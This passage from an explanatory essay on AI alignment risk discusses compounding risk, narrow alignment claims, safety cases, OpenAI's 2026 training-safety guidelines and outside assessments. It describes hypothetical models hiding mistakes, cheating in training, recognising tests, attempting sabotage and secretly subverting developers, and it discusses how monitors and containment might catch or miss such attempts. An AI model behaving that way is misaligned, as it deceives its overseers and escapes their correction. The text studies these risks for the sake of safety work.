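Even if a developer judges each model separately, it has to consider how many such decisions it will make, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of cases, as it does for a universal claim. If it accepts a 5% risk of losing alignment in each of 30 independent capability increases, there is a 79% chance that at least one goes wrong. This may be fine if it can repair each loss easily. If a single loss could be irreversible, and the developer wants to keep the total risk below 5%, it can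 accept a risk of only about one in 600 each time.

A formula also can't settle how large *L* should be. People disagree about how to value a small chance of human extinction, and a company that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk to everyone else. Even so, the required evidence should increase with the possible harm and with how hard that harm would be to undo.

### Narrower claims that can support a decision

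Few decisions require a claim about every capability increase. Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know about that model, and someone planning a training run needs to know about the range of capability the run might reach. The table gives three invented examples, with the same kind of test scores as before.

| Narrower claim | Evidence needed | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
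| No loss in this model: the new model does as intended at least as often as the old one, to within two points | Tests of both models under the same conditions | Replacing the old model in its current uses |
| A limited loss up to a stated capability: with the current training method, no model that solves up to 90 tasks will lose more than three points | Results from several models, and a reason to expect the method to keep working in that range | Planning the next training run |
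| A known repair: if a model starts hiding its mistakes, a week of extra training will stop it | Several successful repairs, each followed by long retesting | Starting a run in which a temporary loss would do little harm |

A narrow claim is useful only within its limits. If the new model also gets access to customers' bank accounts, tests of it in the old model's uses may no longer be enough. If a training run produces a model that solves 95 tasks instead of 90, the developer needs new evidence before relying on it. A known repair is valuable while a model is isolated, but not if the model could do serious damage in the week before the repair is finished.

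Evidence about alignment may also not be enough to decide whether to build a system. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On their view, a developer could prove that its next system would be no less aligned than the last and still have a good reason not to build it.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power routinely use safety cases to connect evidence to a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a similar definition that also covers training, and has planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that exist.

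A safety case therefore supports a narrow claim, such as that a certain model is safe enough to review code inside a company. The reasons might be that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage, monitors would probably catch an attempt, and engineers could undo the damage. Someone who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest of these reasons. The case would not apply to the model's successor, or to the same model with internet access.

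Safety cases get harder to write as models improve. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider systems whose actions people can no longer judge efficiently. They explore having another superhuman system point out flaws in the first system's answers, and they set out the assumptions a safety case based on this method would need. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI systems.

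On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety cases be used for training as well as deployment. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that complex new behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

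The guidelines call for alignment training that avoids rewarding models for cheating, containment that keeps them inside isolated environments, and monitoring that catches any remaining misbehaviour. Developers should also set limits beyond which a run can't go ahead, and track whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument before deploying the model, even internally.

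Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge a safety case:

1. Someone outside the team that wrote it prepares a dissenting report, which looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
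4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

These steps put the burden of proof on the team that wants to train the model. They also allow for a good argument turning out to be wrong. But the reviewers all work for the company, so they may share its commercial interests and blind spots. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by calling for auditors to have enough access to check the case.

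Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on lists of risks, which can omit risks nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would make the evidence more useful, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence of a model's propensity to misbehave as a successful one.

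OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access during their training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. These findings would have required re-examining any argument that the isolation was secure.

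By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Alignment becomes more important as the model gets wider access. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, which is a time-to-deployment tax in Leike's sense. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring also added 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

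On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

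- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four claims are much narrower than the claim that capability gains never cost alignment, and Apollo could find evidence against any of them within months. The claim about detection matters most, because the less likely investigators are to notice an attempt, the less we learn when they don't observe one. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and investigators find no sign of it. If they would have noticed an attempt 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%, but if they would have noticed only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 8%.
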